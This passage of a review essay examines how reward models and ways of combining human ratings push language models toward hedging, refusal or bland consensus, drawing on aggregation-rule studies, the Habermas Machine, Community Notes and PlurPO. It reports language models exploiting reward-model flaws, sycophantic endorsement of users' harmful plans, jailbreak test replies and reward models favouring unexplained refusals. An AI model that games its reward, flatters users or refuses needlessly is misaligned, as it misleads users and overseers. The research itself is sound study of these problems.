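| Full compliance | 5.52 | 5.35 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 4.41 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.84 | 4.25 |
| Refusal with an offer of related information | 2.78 | 3.58 |
| Refusal without an explanation | 2.07 | 2.72 |

Zheng and colleagues tested five reward models and one GPT-4o judge, which often ranked partial compliance last, although people liked it far more than any open refusal. When the prompt included a malicious reason, several of them ranked the unexplained refusal first, the reply people liked least. On a set of requests that look harmful, two of the reward models ranked full compliance first whatever the reason, while others ranked it lower.

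Zheng and colleagues conclude that reward models score partial compliance too low. That holds if the goal is user satisfaction, but participants playing a malicious role also preferred full compliance, so satisfaction cannot be the only standard. The transparency ratings are another reason for caution, because people rated a reply that concealed its refusal as slightly more transparent than one that refused and explained why. A reward model may be right to score such vague replies lower, even when this conflicts with users' ratings.

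Reward models don't favour all kinds of hedging. They tend to penalise expressions of doubt and often rank vague replies below open refusals, while model judges reward replies that cover several readings of a question. This may be because they reward the amount of usable content, and a reply that covers several readings has more of it than a vague or doubtful one.

### Twenty-five ratings for each answer

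Three to five raters give only a rough picture of how people disagree. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They also had 25 people compare each of 500 pairs of answers. People often disagreed about which answer they preferred, even though the average ratings were similar.

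Jiang and colleagues compared average human ratings with the scores of six leading reward models and four model judges. The scores tracked the human averages less well on answers that people disagreed about and on answers of similar average quality. They argue that reward models give clearly different scores to answers that people like equally on average, which pushes language models towards one kind of answer for no good reason.

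Part of the drop could come from how the researchers selected the answers. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is highest when the 25 ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5. An even spread has a mean of 3, so the most contested answers all have averages close to 3, and any grader would find it hard to rank them in the same order as people do. Contested pairs have the same problem, since an even split leaves little difference between the two average ratings. Other ways of selecting the contested answers gave the same result, but most measures of disagreement would narrow the range of averages similarly.

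A weaker correlation also does not show which answers the reward models overrate. The correlation would fall whether they overrated bland metaphors or striking ones.

### Leaning towards one group

A reward model's errors may reflect one group's opinions. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of Americans. Each model scored every option, and a formula converted the scores into shares, with higher scores giving larger shares. Elle used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far these shares were from the answers of 60 demographic groups.

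The models differed widely in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and groups with more extreme political views less well. Telling a model which group to represent made little difference. Elle concludes that reward models consistently favour some groups' opinions over others'.

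However, flat scores could produce a similar ranking. A model that scores two options equally will perfectly match a group that splits 50 to 50, but will differ by 40 percentage points on each option from a group that splits 90 to 10. If poorly informed models give fairly even scores, they will all seem closest to the most divided groups, and partisans will seem badly represented. The shared ranking therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the models favour Southerners' views.

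Tests with stereotypes show clearer leanings. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading reward models gave higher scores to sentences that go against stereotypes about race and religion, but to stereotypical sentences about gender and professions. These leanings cancelled out, so the models' average bias was close to zero. Similarly, a reward model that favours one side on guns and the other on taxes would look centrist on average without favouring midpoint answers.

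Elle also tested how reward models score a non-answer that is sometimes correct. Each question in the BBQ dataset asks which of two people in a short story did something. Half the stories don't contain this information, and for those "unknown" is the right answer. The reward model Beaver never gave "unknown" the top score, whereas Pythia-1B did so very often, and the most accurate models mostly did so where it was right. These models date from 2024 or earlier and some are very small. Still, all of them were trained on preference data, and Beaver and Pythia-1B scored the same non-answer in opposite ways.

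### From scores to written answers

An audit measures the scores of answers that somebody has already chosen. A language model's answers after training on those scores also depend on what it wrote before training and on how strongly training favours high scores.

A high β can turn a small lead in score into a large majority of answers, but the final share of those answers also depends on their starting share. Suppose a reward model scores every two-sided answer 1 point above every one-sided answer, and β is 4. A language model that starts by writing two-sided answers half the time will end up writing them 98% of the time, while one that starts at 1% will reach only 36%, even though the audit result is the same in both cases.

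An audit's summary figure can also mislead. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which studies answers that agree with the user's opinion, proves that one type of answer can win most comparisons with another and still have a lower average score. In an invented example, every one-sided answer scores 0, nine in ten two-sided answers score 2, and the tenth is so poor that it scores −20. The two-sided answers win 79% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula, yet their average is −0.2. Training with β at 1 would raise their share from 50% to 87% because the language model would stop writing the poor ones, but an auditor who looked at the average would predict a fall.

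Language models also find answers that no auditor thought to include. Fang and colleagues compared a Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels, another trained on majority labels, and an ordinary mean-and-variance model. The three were about equally good at picking the best of several answers that a small language model had already written. When Fang and colleagues used each one to train that language model by reinforcement learning, answer quality soon fell with the majority-label and mean-and-variance models, because the language model had learned to exploit flaws in their scores. Quality held up better with soft labels. They measured quality with a separate reward model and didn't count hedges, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of the three trained language models became more evasive.

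## What changes when ratings are combined differently

Developers can turn the same ratings into opposite training targets. Suppose ten raters score two answers about gun laws from 1 to 5. One answer argues only for stricter laws, and six raters give it a 5 while the other four give it a 1. The other answer is balanced, and all ten give it a 3.

| Aggregation rule | One-sided answer | Balanced answer | Winner |
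|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 6 votes | 4 votes | One-sided |
| Mean rating | 3.4 | 3 | One-sided |
| One random rater | Wins 60% of the time | Wins 40% of the time | Usually one-sided |
| Lowest rating | 1 | 3 | Balanced |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 1.44 | 3 | Balanced |
| Unanimous preferences only | – | – | Neither (the pair drops out) |

The standard deviation is 1.96 for the one-sided answer and 0 for the balanced one. Because the means are only 0.4 apart, subtracting even a quarter of the standard deviation from each mean puts the balanced answer ahead.

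The result depends on the ratings as much as on the rule. If everyone rated the balanced answer 4, as in the earlier example, it would win by the mean too. A refusal that everyone rates 1 ties with the one-sided answer on lowest rating and loses under every other rule. Rules that penalise disagreement therefore help answers that nobody dislikes, and raters can still dislike an answer that takes no position.

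Evidence on how these rules affect hedging is mostly indirect, because researchers have usually measured something else, such as toxicity or the choice between a harmful reply and a refusal. A small Malaysian study comes closest to measuring the effect directly, because it compares answers written to be diplomatic with answers written to take a side.

### Five ways to handle disagreement

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained language models on the same ratings combined in five ways. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to questions about gender. An uncensored language model wrote the answers, sometimes with instructions to reply as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Each participant rated five answers on a five-point scale for toxicity and four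 other qualities. On average, 3.1 people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and their ratings differed about 85% of the time.

The researchers then trained seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO scores each answer by how much the language model's probability of giving it has changed since the start of training. It puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the model so that higher-rated answers score above lower-rated ones. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1.

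| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity | Labels available |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average rating, rounded to a whole point | −0.229 | 1,761 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | −0.158 | 1,761 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 | About 260 |

The last column is calculated from the numbers of answers, raters and disagreements. Ali and colleagues do not report how many training pairs each method produced, and they did not hold the number constant.

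Keeping only unanimous ratings left about a twentieth as many labels as keeping every rating, so dataset size could explain much of its poor result. Size may also explain part of the gap between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote. But averaging started from the same number of labels as majority voting and reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping every rating, so size is probably not the only cause.

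A likelier reason is that majority voting works poorly with three raters and five options. If the raters give an answer 1, 2 and 4, there is no majority, and the tie-break picks one rating at random. The average, 2.33, uses all three. This would also explain why majority voting did little better than relying on one rater.

These results do not measure hedging. A language model can become less toxic by expressing milder opinions, presenting both sides or refusing to answer, and the toxicity score does not distinguish between these. Curt refusals are unlikely to explain the whole drop, because models trained on toxicity ratings also scored 0.068 higher on emotional awareness. However, sympathetic refusals could score well on both measures.

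Training on women's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.035 more than training on men's, which is less than half the difference between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote. The training algorithm had a larger effect. When the researchers trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO cut toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, cut it by 0.020.

Ali and colleagues also tested coarser rating scales. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. For the three-point scale, the researchers merged the existing ratings into "agree", "neutral" and "disagree". For the two-point scale, they then dropped the neutral ratings, which left less data as well as less detail.

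Dropping neutral ratings could greatly affect hedged answers. In the gun example, it would delete all ten ratings of the balanced answer and leave every rating of the one-sided argument. A three-point scale would keep the balanced answer's ratings but treat a 4 and a 5 as the same. Even on a five-point scale, a 3 is ambiguous because people tend to avoid the ends of such scales whatever they are rating.

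### Penalising disagreement

Some methods deliberately mark down answers that divide raters, using reward models that predict a spread of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues call their version distributional preference learning and built it in two forms. One is a simpler mean-and-variance model than the one Zhang and colleagues later built. It predicts comparisons with

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

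where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that A wins 92% of comparisons. If both standard deviations are 2, the prediction falls to 64%. The other form, the categorical model, spreads each answer's probability over ten evenly spaced scores, so the distribution can have two peaks.

They tested both on a dataset in which raters had compared some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The questions usually showed which standard applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite standard. The disagreement in this experiment is therefore between two labelling goals, and much of it comes from a language model. The mean-and-variance model detected this disagreement. Differences between the answers accounted for 53% of the variation in its scores when it was trained on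 the mixed data, compared with 89% for helpfulness labels alone and 77% for harmlessness labels alone.

Siththaranjan and colleagues then ranked answers by the 0.01 quantile of their predicted scores instead of the mean. An answer would score below this value only 1% of the time. The test used 187 pairs of replies, one harmful and one safe, to jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help). Helpfulness accuracy in the table comes from separate, harmless questions.

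| Reward model | Prefers the harmful reply | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by low quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by low quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the low quantile reduced the categorical model's preference for harmful replies from 32.1% to 13.4%. The improvement over an ordinary reward model is smaller, since that model's figure was 25.1%. The prompts and chatbots date from 2023 and the reward models were built on Llama 2, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

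The safe replies were typically refusals, so in effect the rule made reward models favour non-answers where they were the right response. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a language model on the new scores or test the rule on political questions.

Scoring answers by their 0.01 quantile would penalise good divisive answers as well as bad ones. Suppose a reward model gives a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 both to instructions for cutting down a stop sign (a request from the jailbreak test) and to a sound argument for stricter gun laws. A bland alternative to each answer has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The 0.01 quantile of a normal distribution lies 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so both divisive answers score −1.33, below the bland alternatives at −0.47.

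A milder quantile doesn't separate the gun argument from the instructions either. At the 0.20 quantile, both score 0.16 and the bland answers score −0.17, so both divisive answers win. To treat them differently, a developer needs to know why raters disagree, which the mean and standard deviation cannot show.

### Helping the worst-off group

Max-min training tries to maximise the lowest average reward among groups of raters. Unlike the lowest-rating rule in the gun example, it does not necessarily favour balanced answers, because a language model gives many replies and can vary them.

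Suppose the six supporters of stricter laws and the four opponents each give their own side's argument a 5 and the other side's a 1. A language model that argues for stricter laws in half its replies and against them in the other half averages 3 from each group. Under max-min training, a model that always gives the balanced answer scores the same if both groups give that answer an average of 3, higher if they give it 3.5, and lower if they give it 2.5.

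Applying a max-min rule to single replies rewards compromise much more strongly than applying it to a model's overall behaviour. If developers take the lowest group score for each reply and then average over replies, the alternating model scores only 1, and the balanced answer scores much higher.

Using group averages instead of individual ratings also makes the rule less sensitive to mistakes. If each rater has a 10% chance of giving a 1 by accident, the lowest of three ratings is an accidental 1 about 27% of the time, and the lowest of ten about 65% of the time. More ratings therefore make the lowest individual rating less reliable, but make a group average more reliable.

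*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods such as MaxMin-RLHF (2024), which aims to protect the worst-off group, can take account of different preferences and still select one response per prompt. Protecting that group does not necessarily preserve several acceptable answers.

### Soft labels and margins

A soft label preserves the raters' split without penalising disagreement. If the one-sided gun answer has a 60% label, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model scores it only slightly higher than the compromise, by 0.41. A language model that initially writes the two answers equally often would, after training, write the one-sided answer 60% of the time with β at 1, and 84% of the time if training favoured high scores four times as strongly. Soft labels therefore reduce the pressure towards the majority's favourite, but they don't make the compromise score highest.

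Results from a related task suggest that soft labels change a classifier's confidence more than its decisions. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained text classifiers on HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 social media posts. Three crowdworkers had labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on almost half. On contested posts, a classifier trained on majority labels was 57.9% accurate and one trained on soft labels was 57.7% accurate. Both were about 80% accurate where the crowdworkers agreed.

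Soft labels made the classifier less confident when it was wrong. On posts where crowdworkers were split between "hateful" and "offensive", its average confidence in wrong answers was 65%, compared with 71% for the classifier trained on majority labels. The accuracy test could show little beyond this, because it counted only the majority label as correct and gave no credit for predicting the label the minority chose.

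Muhumuza and colleagues also trained a classifier with a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged the outputs. Its confidence on those mistakes fell to 50%. But on contested posts that the majority had called offensive, its accuracy was 25%, compared with 45% for the majority-label classifier. "Offensive" lies between "normal" and "hateful", so accuracy on these posts should have risen if averaging drew predictions towards the middle. The classifier chose the label with the highest average probability, which need not be the middle one. The experiment is only an analogy for hedging, because it involved no reward model or chatbot answers.

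Margins use information about disagreement in a different way, by demanding a wider gap in scores when people agree. In *Beyond the Binary* (2024), Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues subtract a margin *m* from the gap before computing the Bradley-Terry penalty:

$$\text{penalty} = -\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)}}$$

If *k* of *n* judges prefer one answer, the margin is |*k* − *n*/2| divided by *n*/2. It is 1 when all ten judges agree, 0.2 when they split six to four and 0 when they split evenly. If the two answers' scores differ by 1, the penalty is 0.69 for the unanimous vote, 0.37 for the six-to-four split and 0.31 for the even split. Training therefore pushes hardest to separate the scores of two answers when the judges agree on which is better.

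The ten judgements came from Llama 3 70B because collecting them from people would have cost too much. The original human label still determined which answer should win, so a margin can shrink the lead of a one-sided answer over a balanced one, but it does not reverse the label.

Padmakumar and colleagues retrained the OpenAssistant reward model (the DeBERTa model that also penalises uncertainty wording) with these margins. To test it, three annotators looked at 150 pairs of answers and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. On the 106 pairs whose prompts allowed several correct answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On the 44 pairs whose prompts had one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. The gain is modest, the sample is small, and the estimates are three people's guesses about public opinion. The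 test measured how well the model predicts a split in preferences, and no answers were classified as hedged.

### Leaving out inconsistent raters

All these methods assume that a rating reflects a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings do not, because people often answer without having an opinion or form one on the spot. They found that when people in PRISM, a dataset of scored chatbot conversations, rated nearly identical material more than once, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

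In another example, a chatbot gave a neutral answer when asked whether Kanye West is a good role model, and the same person scored it 87 once and 54 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater has in mind. If this is common, ratings of neutral answers will vary even when raters have no conflicting values, and a rule that penalises spread could penalise those answers too.

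Ghafouri and colleagues left out the most inconsistent raters in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are. This changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It also made the combined judgement stricter, because the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm on the 100-point scale. If a developer used these verdicts to decide which requests a chatbot should refuse, the chatbot would probably give more non-answers.

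However, the stricter verdicts are not necessarily more accurate. Someone who scores every dangerous prompt above 90 cannot give two of them scores 15 points apart, so strict raters may look consistent only because they use the top of the scale. Someone who scores everything at 50 would also look perfectly consistent. A consistency filter can therefore favour certain rating habits, including choosing the midpoint. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered data and leave open whether filtering would improve one.

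Filtering also risks discarding real differences of opinion. HateXplain's crowdworkers highlighted the words that led them to their label. Among pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, 73% highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some highlighted exactly the same ones. They had apparently read the post the same way but had different thresholds for calling it hateful. A developer can check for this kind of disagreement by asking different people for reasons, and for inconsistency by asking the same person twice, but most preference datasets include neither check.

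### When several answers are acceptable

Majority votes and pairwise comparisons force a choice even when raters would accept either answer. Chua and colleagues instead asked 20 Malaysians to judge each answer separately, using questions about contested subjects such as religion, language policy and work. For each question, three of them marked each of three answers as acceptable or not, and they could accept all three or none. The final data covered 107 questions and 321 sets of judgements.

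A different language model wrote each of the three answers. The first model was told to agree with the position in the question, the second to disagree, and the third to be diplomatic by setting out the tension between competing values without taking a side. The third answer is two-sided, so this study comes close to measuring how the aggregation rule affects hedging.

| Intended stance | Questions where it is the single winner | Questions where a majority accepts it | Share of all judgements that accept it |
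|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 57 | 79 | 66% |
| Disagree | 36 | 80 | 69% |
| Diplomatic | 14 | 73 | 60% |

On 85 of the 107 questions (79%), a majority accepted at least two answers. Choosing a single winner made the diplomatic answer look unpopular, although most judgements accepted it. For example, a single-winner rule would keep only the practical advice on a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three participants accepted that answer, but two also accepted the diplomatic one because it balanced moral principle against career obligations.

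The effect on training data could be large. Diplomatic answers would make up 13% of the good examples if a developer used only the winners, and 31% if the developer used every answer that a majority accepted. Chua and colleagues did not train a model on either set, so it is unknown how much of this difference would appear in a chatbot's replies.

The comparison is also imperfect because the language models did not always follow their instructions, and on sensitive questions they sometimes all gave hedged or non-committal answers. Each stance came from a different model, so differences in style may have affected the judgements. On 44 questions, two or more answers tied for first place, so the diplomatic answer's 14 wins depend partly on how the researchers broke ties. The acceptance counts do not depend on tie-breaking. They suggest that rewarding every acceptable answer would remove most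 of the diplomatic answer's disadvantage without putting it ahead, because participants accepted it less often than either of the others.

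## Systems trained to write what opposing groups accept

Some developers explicitly design systems to write text that opposing groups will accept. If rewarding broad approval produces hedged or midpoint answers, these systems should show it most clearly. Depending on the system, the text may be a joint statement on a political question, a factual note under a social media post, or advice about a personal conflict. Most of the studies measured approval carefully but vagueness only indirectly.

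### A prediction for each member of the group

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, to write consensus statements for small groups. Their 3,211 participants, all in the UK, worked in 746 groups on questions such as whether to lower speed limits.

Each person first wrote a short opinion. The language model generated 16 candidate statements from these opinions. A reward model then used each person's opinion to predict how much that person would agree with each candidate. Unlike an ordinary reward model, it made a separate prediction for each group member. A formula combined the predictions into a score for each candidate, and participants rated the top-scoring statement from 1 to 7 for agreement and for quality.

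The formula is a welfare function, a rule from economics for combining individual benefits:

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \cdots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s predicted agreement, and α sets how much weight the rule gives to the least satisfied people. At α = 0 the rule is the mean, and as α grows it approaches the lowest score in the group. (At α = 1, where the formula is undefined, the rule uses the *n*th root of the product of the scores.) For example, if four people would give one statement 7, 7, 7 and 1, and another statement 5 each, the first scores higher at α = 0, by 5.5 to 5, but the second scores higher at α = 1, by 5 to 4.3.

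In the experiments, changing α did not reliably affect average agreement or the agreement of the strongest dissenter. Bakker and colleagues point out that ranking by the mean had already raised both. Changing α can change the winning statement only if the candidates include one that most people love and someone hates, and a model trained to write consensus statements may rarely produce such a statement.

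Participants preferred the trained model's statements to those of prompted models more than 70% of the time. They also preferred its best statement to the best opinion written by another group member 65% of the time. The groups were split on about half of the questions, and on 41% of those, at least one of the model's statements got "somewhat agree" or better from everyone in the group.

A platitude should please people equally whether or not the model was given their opinions. Bakker and colleagues secretly withheld some people's opinions from the model. Those people agreed with its statements 0.47 points less, on the 7-point scale, than people whose opinions were included. Both groups rated the quality about equally. So some of the approval depended on content that reflected particular people's opinions, although the gap is modest and people may also have preferred the statements because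 they were well written.

In a randomly chosen example about speed limits, two people were broadly content with the current limits and a third wanted lower ones. The consensus statement kept the limits, called for stricter enforcement near schools, and proposed teaching drivers about pollution and fuel use. It adopts the majority's position on the limits rather than a midpoint and offers the dissenter something else, though few people would object to more driver education.

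### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) developed this approach into the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The machine replaces the welfare function with a simulated election. Its reward model predicts how each person would rank the candidate statements, and the machine counts these predicted rankings as votes. The real participants then rank a few statements, write criticisms of the winner, and rank a new set that takes the criticisms into account.

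In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) argue for using rankings because averaging scores assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's and lets people gain influence by exaggerating. They also report that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed.

The election uses the Schulze method, a voting rule that near-copies of an option cannot distort. In the earlier near-copy example, it would still choose L, the majority's favourite, over M, the compromise, because L beats every other answer head to head. The rule therefore does not inherently favour compromises, and a compromise wins only if it is among the candidates and people rank it highly.

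The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one person in each the mediator. Mediators earned a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals. Their statements were also shorter (105 words against 126), but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

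Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative than the mediators'. This is evidence against the idea that the machine succeeded by leaving things out. But the result is only relative. The mediators were also trying to write something everyone would accept, so their statements may have been vague too.

The participants' criticisms provide a second check on whether people wanted only inoffensive wording. If they did, using their specific objections should have made little difference. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. To rule out a simple preference for whichever statement came last, Tessler and colleagues gave another 50 groups some new statements that used the groups' criticisms and some that ignored them. The groups ranked the ones that used the criticisms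 higher.

To measure how much minority opinions influenced the machine's statements, the researchers converted each text into numbers and measured its position between "agree" and "disagree". The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. If the majority is at +1 and the minority at −1, those weights put the statements at 0.42 and 0.28, while a midpoint answer would be at 0. The statements were therefore compromises that leaned towards the majority, though less so after the minority had objected.

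People's own views also changed. After a group discussed a question through the machine, the majority's lead over the minority grew by about eight percentage points, while it did not change in groups that only read one another's opinions. In a citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit did not change.

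An explainer on the forum LessWrong, *habermas machine*, describes a discussion of whether voting should be compulsory. The winning statement acknowledged the benefits of compulsory voting but mainly opposed it, and proposed that the government spend money on raising turnout without coercion. The machine had added this specific proposal, which no participant had suggested, but it drew attention away from the disputed question of fines. One of the five participants still disagreed with the group at the end.

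Tessler and colleagues note that people may endorse a group statement because it describes the disagreement fairly, even if they do not agree with all of it. A shared position and a two-sided answer can therefore both get high endorsement rates, and the rate alone does not distinguish them.

### Notes that both camps find helpful

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets volunteers add short factual notes to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) set out the formula at the core of the system, which predicts the rating that rater *u* will give note *n*:

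$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

The term μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how generous this rater is. The two *f* terms place the rater and the note on a line that the algorithm estimates from past ratings. In practice, the line closely matches the political left-right spectrum. If the rater and the note are on the same side, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's own score, which measures the helpfulness that shared viewpoints cannot explain.

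X shows a note to everyone if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40 and labels it unhelpful if *i*ₙ is −0.08 or lower, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). The invented example below has 80 raters at −1 on the line and 20 at +1. All 100 raters are equally generous, and μ is 0.3.

| Note | Average rating from the 80 | Average rating from the 20 | Overall average | Note's score |
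|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Helpful to both camps | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Bland | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The first two notes have the same average rating, but only the second is shown, because the algorithm attributes the gap between the camps to viewpoint. The third note offends nobody, but everyone finds it only somewhat helpful, and it scores no better than the partisan first note. Under this rule, a note needs active approval from both camps, not just a lack of objections.

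The real algorithm also penalises large terms, and penalises the note's score five times as heavily as the positions on the line, so it attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) adds that X's version uses a single line to avoid overfitting, so people who disagree about something unrelated to that line count as being in the same camp.

Li and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, proposed training language models on this score, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how various kinds of rater would judge a draft, and the note score calculated from those predictions would be the reward. The researchers warn that a model that only maximised the score would quickly settle on "a safe, bland optimum", and suggest an extra reward for notes with a new style or approach.

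Their warning is a forecast, since they did not train a model. Their main concern is style, so the warning need not conflict with the bland note's low score in the table. Thousands of notes could sound alike and still each give a useful fact and a source.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested an AI note writer on X between November 2025 and January 2026. They prompted GPT-5-mini to write notes from evidence that another model had collected, without training it on ratings. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, they estimated that left-leaning and neutral raters rated the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, while right-leaning raters rated them only about 0.01 higher.

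X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes, and labelled 1% of the AI notes and 4% of the human notes unhelpful. The same pattern would appear if the AI notes were inoffensive but nobody valued them much. However, most of the human notes came first and collected more ratings, and the algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes, at 0.21 against 0.18.

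The AI notes were also longer (36 words against 27) and cited more sources. Raters found them more neutral in tone but no less substantive. Among ratings below "helpful", raters called the AI notes argumentative or biased less often (15% against 22%) and complained of missing key points about equally often for both (38% and 39%). The only complaint that was clearly more common for the AI notes was that the note was unnecessary (37% against 26%), often because the AI writer had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

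X's own AI writer matches the proposal more closely, because one of its two writing models had extra training on Community Notes data. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the AI writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed to everyone. Other models discard drafts that they predict will fail, partly by comparing them with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. The system also deletes published notes whose early ratings look poor.

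All this selection favours notes that resemble past successes, so a drift towards blandness would be most likely to appear here. Miller and colleagues measured how often notes succeeded, how fast they arrived and how many ratings they used. Those figures would not show whether the notes had become more alike.

Community Notes leave little room for hedging. A note saying that a photograph comes from a different war has to make a claim that readers can check, and both sides can accept the evidence without agreeing about the war. No such evidence can settle a question about what somebody ought to do.

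### A veto for everyone affected

Language models often take the user's side in personal conflicts, a habit that researchers call social sycophancy. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, trained models to prefer advice that everyone affected would accept. Their method, PlurPO, needs no human raters. The model in training and a frozen copy of it go through four steps for each prompt:

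1. The frozen copy lists people other than the user whom the advice affects, and keeps the three most relevant. For a busy researcher who wants AI to write their conference reviews, it kept the papers' authors, the academic overseeing the reviews and the researcher's partner.
2. The model in training writes ten answers. Some reply to the user directly, some take the viewpoint of one of the three people, and some respond to a version of the story told from another person's point of view. This ensures that a few answers disagree with the user.
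3. The frozen copy labels each answer as endorsing the user or pushing back, then judges whether each of the three people, and the user, would accept or veto it.
4. An answer that all four accept becomes the winner in a pair with an answer that at least one of them vetoes.

The model then trains on these pairs with a variant of DPO. Max-min training protects the worst-off group's average over many replies, but here a single objection is enough to reject an individual answer. A rule this strict should produce noncommittal answers if nobody objects to them.

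The models' endorsement rate for users who said they intended harm fell from 34.4% to 3.4%. On general advice, the gap between the models' endorsement rate and that of human advisers shrank from 17.8 to 8.0 percentage points, averaged over four models. The general advice result is a little less impressive than it looks, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had tuned the method to match the human rate on separate questions of the same kind. They kept the same settings for the statements of intended harm.

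These endorsement rates are the share of endorsements among answers that explicitly endorse or criticise the user's action. They leave out neutral answers, so a model could lower its rate without taking a position more often. The next table gives the share of all Qwen3-8B answers that took an explicit position.

| Version of the model | General advice | Statements of harmful intent |
|---|---|---|
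| Original | 11.5% | 15.7% |
| Original, told to "be critical" | 25.3% | 51.1% |
| Trained to be neutral | 7.8% | 0.6% |
| PlurPO | 28.2% | 85.5% |

The remaining answers were neutral or endorsed the user only implicitly, so at most 14.5% of PlurPO's answers to harmful statements were neutral, compared with up to 99.4% for the model trained to be neutral. On general advice, however, PlurPO gave no explicit verdict in 72% of its answers.

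If Qwen3-8B had the endorsement rates of 34.4% and 3.4%, explicit endorsements of harmful plans fell only from roughly 5 to 3 in every 100 answers, while explicit criticisms rose from roughly 10 to 83. On these figures, PlurPO mostly turned answers that took no clear position into criticism.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained the neutral baseline directly to avoid taking a position. A language model labelled answers as endorsing, critical or neutral, and the baseline was trained to prefer the neutral ones. It stopped giving verdicts but was still not impartial. On statements of harmful intent, it accepted the user's version of events and validated their feelings significantly more often than PlurPO did.

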